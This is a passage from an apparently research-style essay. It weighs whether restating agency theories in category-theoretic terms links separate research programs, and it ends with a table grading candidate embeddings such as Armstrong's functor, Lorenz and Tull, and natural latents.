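The reply is right about the value of precise definitions. But in all three cases, researchers improved a theory by restating it in categorical terms, which they can do without sharing a language with any other program. The natural latents result also shows that the diagrams don't have to be categorical. So these gains are a good reason to use category theory within a program, but only weak evidence that it will connect one program to another.

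A better test of an embedding is whether it rules anything out. The definition of a model in the internal model principle does, because a 24-hour clock isn't a model of a 12-hour clock, and a heater that must keep reacting to draughts doesn't satisfy the assumptions. Merely stating that a theory of agency embeds in Chu spaces doesn't rule anything out.

The candidates compare as follows:

| Candidate | What it connects | Status of the result | Grade | Known later use |
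|---|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong's functor | Some generalised models and Cartesian frames | Proof covers only morphisms with both functions onto | Embedding, with loss | None |
| Baltieri and colleagues | Control theory and Bayesian filtering | Proved for systems without inputs | Transported theorem | Discussed at a conference in 2026 |
| Englberger and Dhami | Detailed and simplified causal models | Main equivalence false; do-calculus result partly needs rechecking | Transported theorem within one theory | Corrected in 2026 |
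| Lorenz and Tull | Several definitions of causal abstraction | Proved | Embedding within one field | None |
| *Kosoy’s infrabayesian monad □ is given by P+∘Δ∘(−+2)* | Infra-Bayesian beliefs and sets of distributions | Proposed on a forum | Possible embedding | None |
| *A categorical formalization of epistemic uncertainty frameworks* | Interval probability and bipolar possibility theory | Proved | Equivalence, but not of agent theories | None |
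| *A Solomonoff Inductor Walks Into a Bar* | Natural latents and algorithmic information theory | Proved without category theory | Transported theorem, by reusing the proof | None |
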